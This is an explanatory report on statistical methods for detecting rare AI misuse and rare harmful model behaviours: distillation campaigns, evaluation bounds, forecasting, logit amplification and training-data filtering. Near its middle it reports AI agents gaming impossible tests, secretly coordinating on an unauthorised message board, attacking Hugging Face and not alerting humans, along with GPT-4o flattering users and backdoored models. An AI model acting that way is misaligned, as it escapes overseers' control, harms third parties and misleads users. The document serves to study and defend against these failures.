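The detectors also respond when accounts share a topic, whatever their purpose. Khilar simulated harmless groups that ran a standard set of school mathematics questions from 3 or 10 accounts, as a customer testing a model might. These runs set off one of the detectors in 79% to 80% of the earlier weeks, about as often as distillation did. The false-alarm rate of 2% comes from ordinary consumer chats, so a provider whose customers often test models should expect a higher rate.

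The results for simple campaigns also depend on colluders making up much of the traffic. In the main tests, they were 14% to 50% of the accounts. When Khilar reduced their share to 0.4% to 2.5%, no detector both caught the campaigns and kept false alarms low. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 colluders would be 0.05% of the accounts.

A further test suggests that the detector failed because it could no longer identify which accounts belonged to the group. When Khilar combined accounts from different weeks into larger populations, the true group of colluders still scored above the threshold at every size. Leads from other sources could help. When Khilar gave the method 30% of the colluders, it recovered 96% to 100% of them. That result is optimistic because the test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and could choose the best threshold.

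Setting the threshold requires real examples of how ordinary users behave together, so Khilar used whole past weeks. Creating artificial harmless weeks by shuffling accounts from different dates separates students who shared a deadline, which makes the threshold too low. The history also has to be recent. Thresholds set once on early weeks raised alarms in 12% of later harmless weeks instead of the intended 1%, and one measure of coordination among ordinary users roughly doubled between the earlier and later data.

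Khilar also warns against treating several samples from the same week as independent. In one experiment, a detector raised no false alarms in 960 samples. If the samples were independent, the true rate would very probably be below 0.3%. But they came from only 24 weeks, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 12%. The 2% rate is also imprecise, since it comes from 17 weeks. Khilar published all 184 predictions made before the experiments, including the 74 that failed, which makes the work easier to check. But the study is one researcher's analysis of one public collection, and results from a commercial service could be quite different.

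### Linking accounts in real campaigns

Providers usually have more evidence than the requests themselves. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic reported three distillation campaigns run through about 24,000 accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In the DeepSeek campaign, the accounts sent synchronised traffic, followed identical patterns and shared payment methods.

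Shared payments are evidence of a connection between accounts, whatever topics the users ask about. Students in the same class may ask the same question, but they are much less likely to pay with the same card. A change in behaviour can also be evidence. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, the campaign moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is weaker evidence on its own, because many ordinary customers also try a new model on the day it comes out.

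Anthropic lists three typical signs of distillation: a massive volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive structures, and content valuable for training a model. A large company testing Claude before buying it could show all three, much like the mathematics tests in Khilar's experiments. Records linking the accounts to a particular laboratory are therefore stronger evidence than the requests alone.

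In September, Anthropic attributed a further 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and called this the largest distillation campaign it had measured. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) presents the figures as Anthropic's allegations and reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The attributions are Anthropic's claims about its competitors, and outsiders cannot examine the account records.

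### Choosing between requests, accounts and people

Two of the campaigns in Anthropic's September report show how much the unit of counting matters. In the second, according to Anthropic, Moonshot did not tell its customers that it was forwarding their requests to Claude. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
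| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 850 |
| Moonshot, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

The Alibaba campaign made about 100 times as many requests per day as the Moonshot campaign, but used fewer accounts. Anthropic attributes each campaign to a single organisation, but customers with their own unrelated purposes wrote the Moonshot requests. A provider that counted only requests per account would easily notice the Alibaba campaign and could overlook the Moonshot one.

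Counting requests makes sense when the harm grows with volume, as in distillation, where every answer can become training data. But one busy customer can dominate the total. How a provider samples its data can also change what it is counting. Tamkin and colleagues describe two ways of choosing conversations for Clio. If they sample Claude's replies and then look up the conversations, a conversation with 50 replies is up to 50 times as likely to be included as one with a single reply, whereas sampling conversations directly gives both the same chance.

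Counting accounts is better when the evidence is the same unusual pattern in many places, as with the search-engine spam. It is also simple, because the provider already has a record of every account. But the number of accounts may not match the number of users, since one operator can control thousands of accounts and a whole school may share one.

Counting independent people is best for estimating how common a behaviour is, or for deciding how much weight to give repeated requests. It is also the hardest, because the provider has to infer which accounts belong together. Suppose 60 accounts send the same odd prompt. Forty-eight of them share three payment cards, and the other 12 have no known connection to any other account. The provider should then treat the prompt as coming from about 15 sources. If the 48 accounts are also always active at the same times, they may all belong to one operator,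 which would reduce the count to 13.

These links can be wrong. People at a university may share an internet address, so grouping accounts by address alone would treat strangers as one suspect. Khilar's data has this problem because each address counts as an account. Before acting against a group, a provider should look for at least two kinds of link that are unlikely to have the same innocent explanation, such as a shared card and synchronised activity. Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time, which lets it act against the whole group but makes a mistaken link more harmful.

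Privacy minimums should also count people rather than accounts, as far as possible. If the minimum is 20 accounts and one person has 25, a cluster containing only that person's conversations could pass. The provider could then give its analysts a description of one person's behaviour while believing it described a group.

No single count is enough, so a provider can record all three for each cluster and use them to decide what to investigate first. If 5,000 similar requests come from 5,000 accounts with no known connection, the most likely explanation is a popular topic or a shared deadline. If they come from 500 accounts that share four payment cards, the provider should review those accounts, even if every request seems harmless.

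## Judging model behaviours by how often evaluations show them

A provider can compare accounts only once people are using a model. Before release, developers run evaluations, in which they give the model test queries and count how often it does something unwanted. These counts are easy to misread because a behaviour that appears in one answer in 10,000 may matter more than one that appears in one in ten, and a behaviour that never appears in testing can still appear thousands of times after release.

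### How often a behaviour occurs and how much harm it does

The expected harm from a behaviour is roughly the number of answers the model gives, times the share that show the behaviour, times the harm each of those does. Suppose a model puts an unnecessary table in 10% of its answers and gives dangerous medical advice in 0.01%. In a million answers, it produces 100,000 tables and 100 pieces of dangerous advice. If each table wastes two seconds of a reader's time, the total is about 56 hours, which is trivial compared with one serious poisoning that the advice could cause.

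Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found similar differences in frequency. They tested automatic methods that collect two models' answers to the same prompts and describe what one model does more than the other. One description of a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice was that it gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This description pointed to the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of 500 new prompts (3.4%). Between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. A developer who sorted such findings by frequency would see the change in tables before the harmful advice.

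Kempf and colleagues separately record how often a description applies and how reliably it picks the right model, because a single score can be the same for very different descriptions. Suppose the score were the share of prompts where the description fits the right model minus the share where it fits the wrong one. The harmful-advice description would score 3.4 points, but so would a description that applied to every prompt and picked the right model 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Neither frequency nor reliability measures severity, so the developer still has to judge that.

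### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 test queries and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of trials. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean test, we set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

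p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a test with no failures in 1,000 trials puts an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. The result is compatible with up to about 3,000 failures in a million similar queries (2,991 by exact calculation).

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or zero. The bound means only that, if the rate were above 0.3%, a test of this size would find no cases of the behaviour less than 5% of the time. A developer who wants 99% confidence has to use 4.6/n instead, because ln(0.01) is about −4.6.

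Under the rule of three, ruling out rare failures by counting takes a very large number of trials. To show with 95% confidence that a behaviour occurs less than once in a million queries, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure. The number is higher if the grader misses some failures. If it misses one in five, each trial reveals a failure with probability 0.8p, where p is the true failure rate, and the upper bound on p after n trials with no observed failures rises from 3/n to 3.75/n.

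### Dependent trials and different queries

The rule of three assumes that each trial gives new information. Developers often break this assumption by asking the same query several times. Suppose the 1,000 trials are 50 queries with 20 answers each. If the model's behaviour depends entirely on the query, 19 of the 20 answers to each query add nothing, and the developer effectively has only 50 trials. The upper bound is then 3/50, or 6%.

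Most cases lie somewhere between full independence and full dependence. A common approximation is

effective number of trials = n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

where k is the number of answers per query and ρ is the correlation between failures on the same query. For our 1,000 trials, this gives:

| Correlation | Effective number of trials | Upper bound per million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
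| 0.1 | 345 | 8,700 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 31,500 |
| 1 | 50 | 60,000 |

The developer cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no failures. The cautious choice is to count distinct queries, treating rewordings of the same query as one. Khilar's repeated samples from the same week raised the same problem.

The bound can also be wrong if queries after release differ from those in the test, however many independent trials the developer ran. Suppose 1% of real queries are of a kind the test did not include, and the model fails on half of them. Those failures alone come to 5,000 per million queries, well above the clean test's bound of 3,000. If the developer knows nothing about how the model handles that 1%, a safe bound on the overall failure rate must allow for the model failing on all of it, which gives 0.99 × 0.3% + 1%, or about 1.3%.

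People who want the model to fail make this problem worse because they look for queries that cause failures. A test with typical queries gives a developer little evidence of how the model will respond to somebody who has spent a week trying to get round its safeguards.

### Forecasting the most dangerous queries

If a test takes only one answer per query, a query that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts will usually look the same as one that never does. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a sampled answer to the query shows a specified behaviour. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest among many more queries.

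A developer can measure an elicitation probability by sampling many answers to the query and counting how many show the behaviour. If the behaviour is giving one exact sentence, the developer can instead multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of that sentence. The second method takes much less compute, but it misses harmful answers with different wording.

Jones and colleagues then convert each probability p into a score:

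ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.000001 has a score of −2.6, 0.01 has a score of −1.5 and 0.5 has a score of 0.4. A higher score means a more dangerous query. Any score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1, so a forecast can't exceed 100%.

The reason for using this score comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel pattern, the share of items above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises. The logarithm of that share then forms a straight line:

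log(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, using ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a straight line. They then extend the line. If Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, the share is 1/n, so

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

(The paper prints a minus sign before b, which does not follow from its previous line.) The forecast for the highest elicitation probability among n queries is then exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

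No one has proved that elicitation scores follow the Gumbel pattern. Jones and colleagues offer an analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training, then check whether the forecasts are accurate.

### A worked example

Suppose we test 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 0.001, the tenth highest is 0.0001, and the scores of these ten queries lie on a straight line. If we sampled one answer to each query, these ten would together have about a 0.3% chance of producing a harmful answer, so we would almost certainly see no harmful answers in the test.

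One query in 1,000 reaches the highest score, −1.93, and one in 100 reaches the tenth highest, −2.22. The score therefore rises by 0.288 for each tenfold increase in the number of queries. This gives a = −8.0 and b = −22.4, and we can extend the line:

| Number of queries | Score | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.65 | 0.56% |
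| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.07 | 5.4% |

A developer can use this line to estimate the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries, which Jones and colleagues call the worst-query risk. For 100,000 queries, it is 2.1%. Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level. On our line, about one query in 6.6 million would produce a harmful answer at least 10% of the time.

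A third quantity, the aggregate risk, is the probability of getting at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The most dangerous 1,000 of 100,000 queries would together have about a 40% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, even though no single query is likely to have a chance much above 2%. A developer who looked only at the worst query would therefore badly underestimate the risk.

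### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used a model to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely four Claude models were to answer each query with a specific harmful sentence. They then fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and used it to forecast the highest probability for any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

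They compared the results with a log-normal fit, which assumes that the scores of all the test queries follow a bell curve. That method uses the mean and standard deviation of every score, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast for the most dangerous ones. These are the average errors in powers of ten, with the last two rows based on 1,000 test queries:

| Forecast | Ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
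|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten means a forecast was wrong by a factor of about 50. Even so, 72% of the worst-query forecasts from the ten highest scores were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method is therefore often roughly right but occasionally very wrong, and a developer with a single forecast can't tell which it is.

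Larger tests made forecasts more accurate. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make a developer think a model is safe. Forecasting from the ten highest scores underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, while the log-normal fit did so 72% of the time and by larger amounts. An unbiased method would underestimate the risk half of the time, so the method based on the ten highest scores overestimates the risk more often than it underestimates it.

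The harmful sentences in these experiments had very low probabilities, and a model can give the same information in many other ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test, sampling at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searching them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. With 100 answers, the lowest estimate above zero is 1%, and a query with no harmful answers has no usable score. When fewer than ten queries had a non-zero estimate, the researchers sampled 500 answers instead.

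The researchers also tested whether developers' instructions could lead a model to choose harmful answers to multiple-choice questions, such as answers that increase its own power. The method's forecasts of the highest probability that any instruction would produce were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. When no instruction in the small test had pushed the probability above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points. The method's advantage was smaller in these cases, which are the ones where a developer most needs a forecast.

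Because the method uses only ten scores, one unusual query can change the slope of the line. The tests covered increases of at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would go well beyond the evidence. Jones and colleagues took the small and large sets from the same source and did not study what happens when the source changes. The forecast depends on who or what wrote the queries as well as on the model, and a more skilful attacker could make the line steeper.

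### Exposing rare behaviours by comparing two models

If a behaviour is too rare to observe, a developer can try to make it more common. Logit difference amplification does this by exaggerating the changes that training made to a model. A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The method, which Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* introduced in 2025, compares the logits before and after training:

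amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

The developer chooses α, which sets how much to exaggerate. They use the amplified logits to pick a token, add it to the text and repeat the calculation for the next one.

Suppose the model must choose between a harmful token and a harmless one. Before training, the harmful token's logit is 9 below the harmless token's, which gives it a probability of 0.012%. Training narrows the gap to 7, which raises the probability to 0.09%. With α = 1, the method narrows the gap by another 2, which raises the probability to 0.67%. Over a whole answer, many such changes can add up to a large effect.

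Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tried the method in three settings:

| Model | Harmful or planted behaviour, normal sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo model 5% of the way through a training stage | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Model with a backdoor, on prompts without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

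By the end of the training stage, the OLMo model complied with the harmful request in about 1 in 100 normal samples, so amplification had given an early warning of a real problem. Normal sampling had found no failures earlier. That result was correct within its limits, since the rule of three allowed a failure rate of up to 6 in 100,000, but it didn't show how further training would change the rate.

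Goodfire warns that the amplified rates overstate, by design, how often the behaviour occurs, and recommends other tools for checking what the method finds. The backdoor result depended on a flaw in the backdoor, which occasionally made the model produce the planted phrase without the trigger. A backdoor that did not affect the model at all on ordinary prompts would give the method nothing to amplify. The method also cannot expose a behaviour that was equally likely before and after training.

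Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, estimates the probability of a rare behaviour by mixing the model with a less safe version of itself. The less safe version might be a copy whose tendency to refuse requests somebody has removed. For each token, the developer calculates

mixed logits = α × logits of the original + (1 − α) × logits of the less safe version

The mixed model is the less safe model when α is 0 and the original when α is 1. The developer measures how often the mixed model complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common enough to count. They then plot the logarithm of that rate against α, fit a straight line and extend it to α = 1. If the mixed model complies 10% of the time at α = 0.4 and 1% of the time at α = 0.6, the line gives 0.01% for the original. A few hundred samples at each setting would be enough to estimate the first two rates,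 but observing a rate of 0.01% directly would take tens of thousands.

The method's developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, a small model, using requests the model had refused 100 times out of 100. They tried to predict which of these requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did as well as sampling the original model directly, with up to 30 times fewer samples. However, the straight line is only a pattern they observed, and it may not hold for other models or behaviours. The estimate could also be too low if the two versions of the model fail in different ways. For example, the less safe version might answer a dangerous question directly, while the original reveals the same information only when writing fiction.

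This method estimates how likely a model is to fail on a given request or test, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast how much worse the most dangerous request becomes as the number of requests grows.

### One evaluation set or many

Developers usually run many evaluation sets, each with its own queries and grading. A behaviour that appears in only one set may be a test artefact, meaning that a fault in the test causes the behaviour or only makes it seem to occur. For example, a grader might count a model as endorsing a threat that it was only quoting. The behaviour may also be a narrow failure, limited to one subject or kind of request, or a general tendency that the other sets gave the model no chance to show.

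An average can hide differences between query sets. Suppose a developer runs six sets of 500 queries. A behaviour that occurs in 12% of answers in one set and never in the others has the same 2% average as one that occurs in 2% of answers in every set. It is better to record the rate in each set and the number of sets where the behaviour appears.

To find the explanation, the developer can change one part of the test at a time. Suppose a model cheats on 20% of the tasks in a coding test, and the developer suspects that it cheats when a task is impossible. These invented results would support different explanations:

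| Explanation | Original test | Same tasks, new grader and wording | Impossible tasks on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test artefact | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Narrow failure | 20% | 19% | 1% |
| General tendency | 20% | 21% | 17% |

Developers should also read a sample of the flagged answers before running anything new, since grading mistakes are often obvious. They can also repair or remove faulty tasks and run the test again. If the cheating stops, they still have to find out whether the faults only made harmless answers look like cheating or gave the model a reason to cheat. If the model did cheat, it could do so again whenever a real user sets an impossible task.

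A behaviour that appears in many sets is stronger evidence of a general tendency only if the sets differ enough. Ten sets that use the same grading model with the same instructions can all contain the same grading error. Sets that share queries or a template can also all show the same narrow failure.

A behaviour's absence from many sets can be misleading too. Kempf and colleagues compared an ordinary Gemma model with one trained to assume that its user was female. Neither of their methods detected the assumption, because the model never expressed it on the prompts they used. Few of those prompts could have drawn it out, and when they looked further, the model expressed it only rarely and inconsistently even on the ones that could. A developer should therefore count only the queries that could draw out the behaviour. If 20 of 1,000 queries are suitable and none shows it, the rule of three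 gives an upper bound of about 15% on how often the behaviour occurs for suitable queries, rather than the 0.3% that comes from counting all 1,000.

A faulty test and a general tendency can be present together, as they were in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Repairing the test might have prevented this attack, but the agents' willingness to attack another company was not a grading error.

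Similar behaviour has been reported elsewhere. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, a Greek news report, says that OpenAI also found agents cheating on tests unrelated to computer security, including one that used a protein database and another that used a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities and motives of AI agents, thought this suggested that the problem may have a deeper cause. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts in which agents shared answers to a web research task, although their developers had tried to stop them from writing to the internet. Its analysis is preliminary, and it links the agents to OpenAI partly through what they wrote about themselves.

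These reports make it less likely that a flaw in one test explains the whole pattern. They don't show how common the behaviour is, because nobody has published the number of comparable tests in which agents behaved well. The cases may also share a cause in training, which would mean they are not independent.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, which evaluates AI models, wants investigators to ask under what conditions an incident occurred, which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. The answers would help distinguish between the three explanations. METR's investigation of the attack did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern.

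### When harmful behaviour is the majority behaviour

Flagging the agents that differ most from their peers works only if most of the peers behave well, which is the assumption that harm is rare. The attack on Hugging Face shows how badly this can fail. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Whether they were a majority depends on the reference set:

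| Reference set | Number of agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agents already on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |
| All agents that used the board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| All agents launched | Tens of thousands | A few per cent at most |

A monitor that compared the 533 agents with one another would have marked the 53 or fewer that stayed out as unusual. One agent that METR describes refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious, so by this measure it would have looked more suspicious than the attackers. About 42% of all 1,200 board users did not join, which is still a minority but too large a group for most rarity rules to flag. Some of these 500 or so had stopped running before the attack began, so we can't assume they all refused.

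The attackers would have looked rare as a share of all agents launched, because many agents never found the board and so had no opportunity to join. That share helps decide how much of the system to investigate, but it is a poor measure of what an agent does once it meets others that are misbehaving.

The 700 agents were also far from 700 independent trials. About 95% of those involved were copies of a single internal research model, and almost all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents influenced one another. Participation among those on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them made a breakthrough and shared it. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but justified carrying on with "task impossible, peers doing it."

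The right count depends on the question. To measure the damage, OpenAI would need to include everything all 700 agents did. To estimate how often its models start such attacks, it would be safer to count the whole episode as one event. The high rate of joining still shows that, in this setting, an agent's peers were not an effective check on its behaviour.

Desirable behaviour was even rarer than refusal. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. METR relied heavily on AI models to analyse the transcripts, so its counts could contain errors, but a few errors would not change the finding that such behaviour was rare.

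Judging agents against a fixed standard, rather than against each other, avoids the problem of misbehaving peers. The agents' instructions allowed only one specified way of completing each task, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was not part of it. A monitor that compared each agent's actions with its instructions could have flagged the attackers however many there were.

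Harmful behaviour can also become normal without any coordination. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It later said that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. None of its release evaluations specifically measured flattery. Asking the old and new versions to comment on the same bad business plan might have revealed the problem. Comparing the new version's answers with one another would not have helped much, because so many had the same fault.

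## Testing a frequency filter and combining it with other evidence

A filter can look good for the same reason that GPT-4o's release evaluations did, which is that nobody tested for what it misses. A developer who reads only the flagged items can learn how many are harmless, but not how much harm got through. A fuller test has five steps:

1. Add known harmful examples, or seeds, to the data and measure the share that the filter catches.
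2. Read a random sample of flagged items to estimate precision.
3. Read a random sample of unflagged items to look for harm that the filter missed.
4. Compare the share of items removed from each language and source.
5. If there is enough computing power, train one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data.

### Measuring recall with seeds

Suppose a filter catches 80 of 100 seeds. Its measured recall is 80%, but another 100 seeds might give a different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

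interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number of seeds and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is about 71% to 87% for 80 seeds caught out of 100, 58% to 92% for 16 out of 20, and 76% to 84% for 320 out of 400.

A range of 71% to 87% can be too wide for the developer to tell whether the filter would stop an attack. If an attacker planted 500 documents, between 67 and 144 would survive the filter. In the main experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 planted documents were too few to create a backdoor, but 144 might be enough.

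The seeds should occur in realistic numbers, because some scores depend on the number of similar items. A filter that measures the distance to the 150th nearest neighbour may catch a tight group of 100 seeds and miss a real group of 250. To test such a filter, the developer can plant 250 similar documents, run the filter, remove them and repeat with a different group. Ten groups count as ten tests, even though they contain 2,500 documents. If the filter catches eight of the ten, the interval for the share of groups caught is 49% to 94%.

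These intervals apply only to harm that resembles the seeds. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Deep Ignorance* when they built a filter for biology text that might help somebody make a weapon. Nearly all their labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge could appear in other forms, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams. They kept every version of a paper in the same data split so that they never tested a classifier on a rewritten copy of something it had trained on.

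Model-written examples can be misleading too. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of several classifiers for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they asked a model to write harmful and harmless ones. The classifier with the best F1 score on these documents (0.96) didn't help when they added it as a second check on real training data. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

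### Reading flagged and unflagged items

The developer should remove the seeds before sampling flagged items, because they would inflate the precision. In the earlier example of 10 million documents, the filter flagged 100,000, of which 200 were harmful. A random sample of 200 flagged documents would contain no harmful ones about two-thirds of the time. By the rule of three, that result would show only that precision is below 1.5%. To measure precision, the developer would have to read far more documents. A sample of 5,000 would contain about ten harmful ones, which gives an interval of 0.11% to 0.37%.

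Precision on a labelled test set is a poor substitute for this step. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' tests, a list of suspicious terms had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%, but about 43% of the test documents were of the kind they wanted to remove. In their main training corpus, the list flagged 8.42% of documents. If 1% of that corpus were such documents, the list's precision there would be only about 12%. They did not measure its precision on the corpus, because labelling enough documents would have been very difficult.

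Reading unflagged items takes longer. To support a claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them are harmful, reviewers must read about 30,000 randomly chosen items without finding a harmful one (3/30,000 = 1/10,000). At one item a minute, that takes 500 hours. If they find one harmful item, they must read about 47,000 in total without finding another to support the same claim. Reviewers who miss some harmful items need to read more. The developer can measure how often reviewers miss them by mixing in a few seeds without telling reviewers which items they are.

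Even this much reading may not rule out a backdoor. Our filter leaves 9.9 million documents unflagged, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 990 harmful ones, and 250 can be enough to create a backdoor. To show that fewer than 100 remain, reviewers would have to read about 297,000 documents without finding a harmful one. Seeds are a more practical test for a small planted group, but reading unflagged items can reveal common kinds of harm that the developer hadn't thought to seed.

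### Comparing groups and retraining

A developer can compare removal rates across parts of a corpus without reading any documents, because the filter has already scored them all. If the filter removes 1% of the whole corpus but 6% of the pages in one language, the developer then reads a sample from that language to find out whether it contains more harmful content or the filter makes more mistakes there.

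O'Brien and colleagues compared what the filter removed from each source and read a few documents from each. Most of those removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, looked like false positives. One was a request for tools to stop people reverse-engineering a program. Another source contained many translation exercises, which the classifier may have misclassified because it was trained only on English. The filter also removed a report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic and an article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short.

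Retraining is the only step that measures what the filter does to the model. For a fair comparison, the filtered and unfiltered models should train on the same amount of text. Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool so that their filtered dataset had as many examples as the unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues went through their filtered data slightly more than once. A third model, trained after removing the same amount of text at random, would show how much of any difference comes from which text was removed. Training is expensive. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' runs took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and the contract covering all their pretraining runs cost $476,000.

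The developer also needs a good test of what the model knows. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge. They found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on its biology questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Three language models all correctly answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question, so O'Brien and colleagues left those out of their main multiple-choice test. Otherwise, a model could still score well by spotting patterns in the answers after a filter had removed the knowledge.

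### Filters that judge content

Some recent filters judge documents by topic instead of by how unusual they are. O'Brien and colleagues built one to protect models that anyone can download and retrain. It first flags documents containing at least two of 6,178 listed terms. It can then either delete all the flagged documents or pass them to a small classifier, which clears some.

They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a final stage, on 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and worked questions. The "answers hidden" column comes from a version of the test that scores each possible answer separately, so the model cannot compare them.

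| Filter | Documents removed, main stage | Documents removed, final stage | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, answers hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list throughout | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list, with classifier in final stage | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Both filters brought the model's accuracy close to chance when it couldn't see the answers, with little change in general ability. The apparent gain in the last row comes mostly from one reading test, where the score rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. That rise may be largely noise, because the paper reports 51.9% for the unfiltered model on the same test in another comparison.

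The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. But they could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt.

Chen and colleagues removed documents that scored above a threshold on a small fine-tuned classifier. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because guessing would score 25%, and the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points. They found no significant drop on tests of prose, code, mathematics, science and general knowledge. They don't report what share of the data the filter removed, so we can't compare that share with the term list's.

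A newer filter works on individual tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and either hid the medical tokens or let the models see them without learning to predict them. In one experiment, they varied the share of tokens filtered from 3% to 50%. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering whole documents did.

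With medical tokens hidden, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored near chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects.

Rathi and Radford also trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer other questions. The model with hidden medical tokens learned this better than the unfiltered one, but the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer who retrains after filtering should therefore check that later safety training still works.

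### Whether rarity would have found the same text

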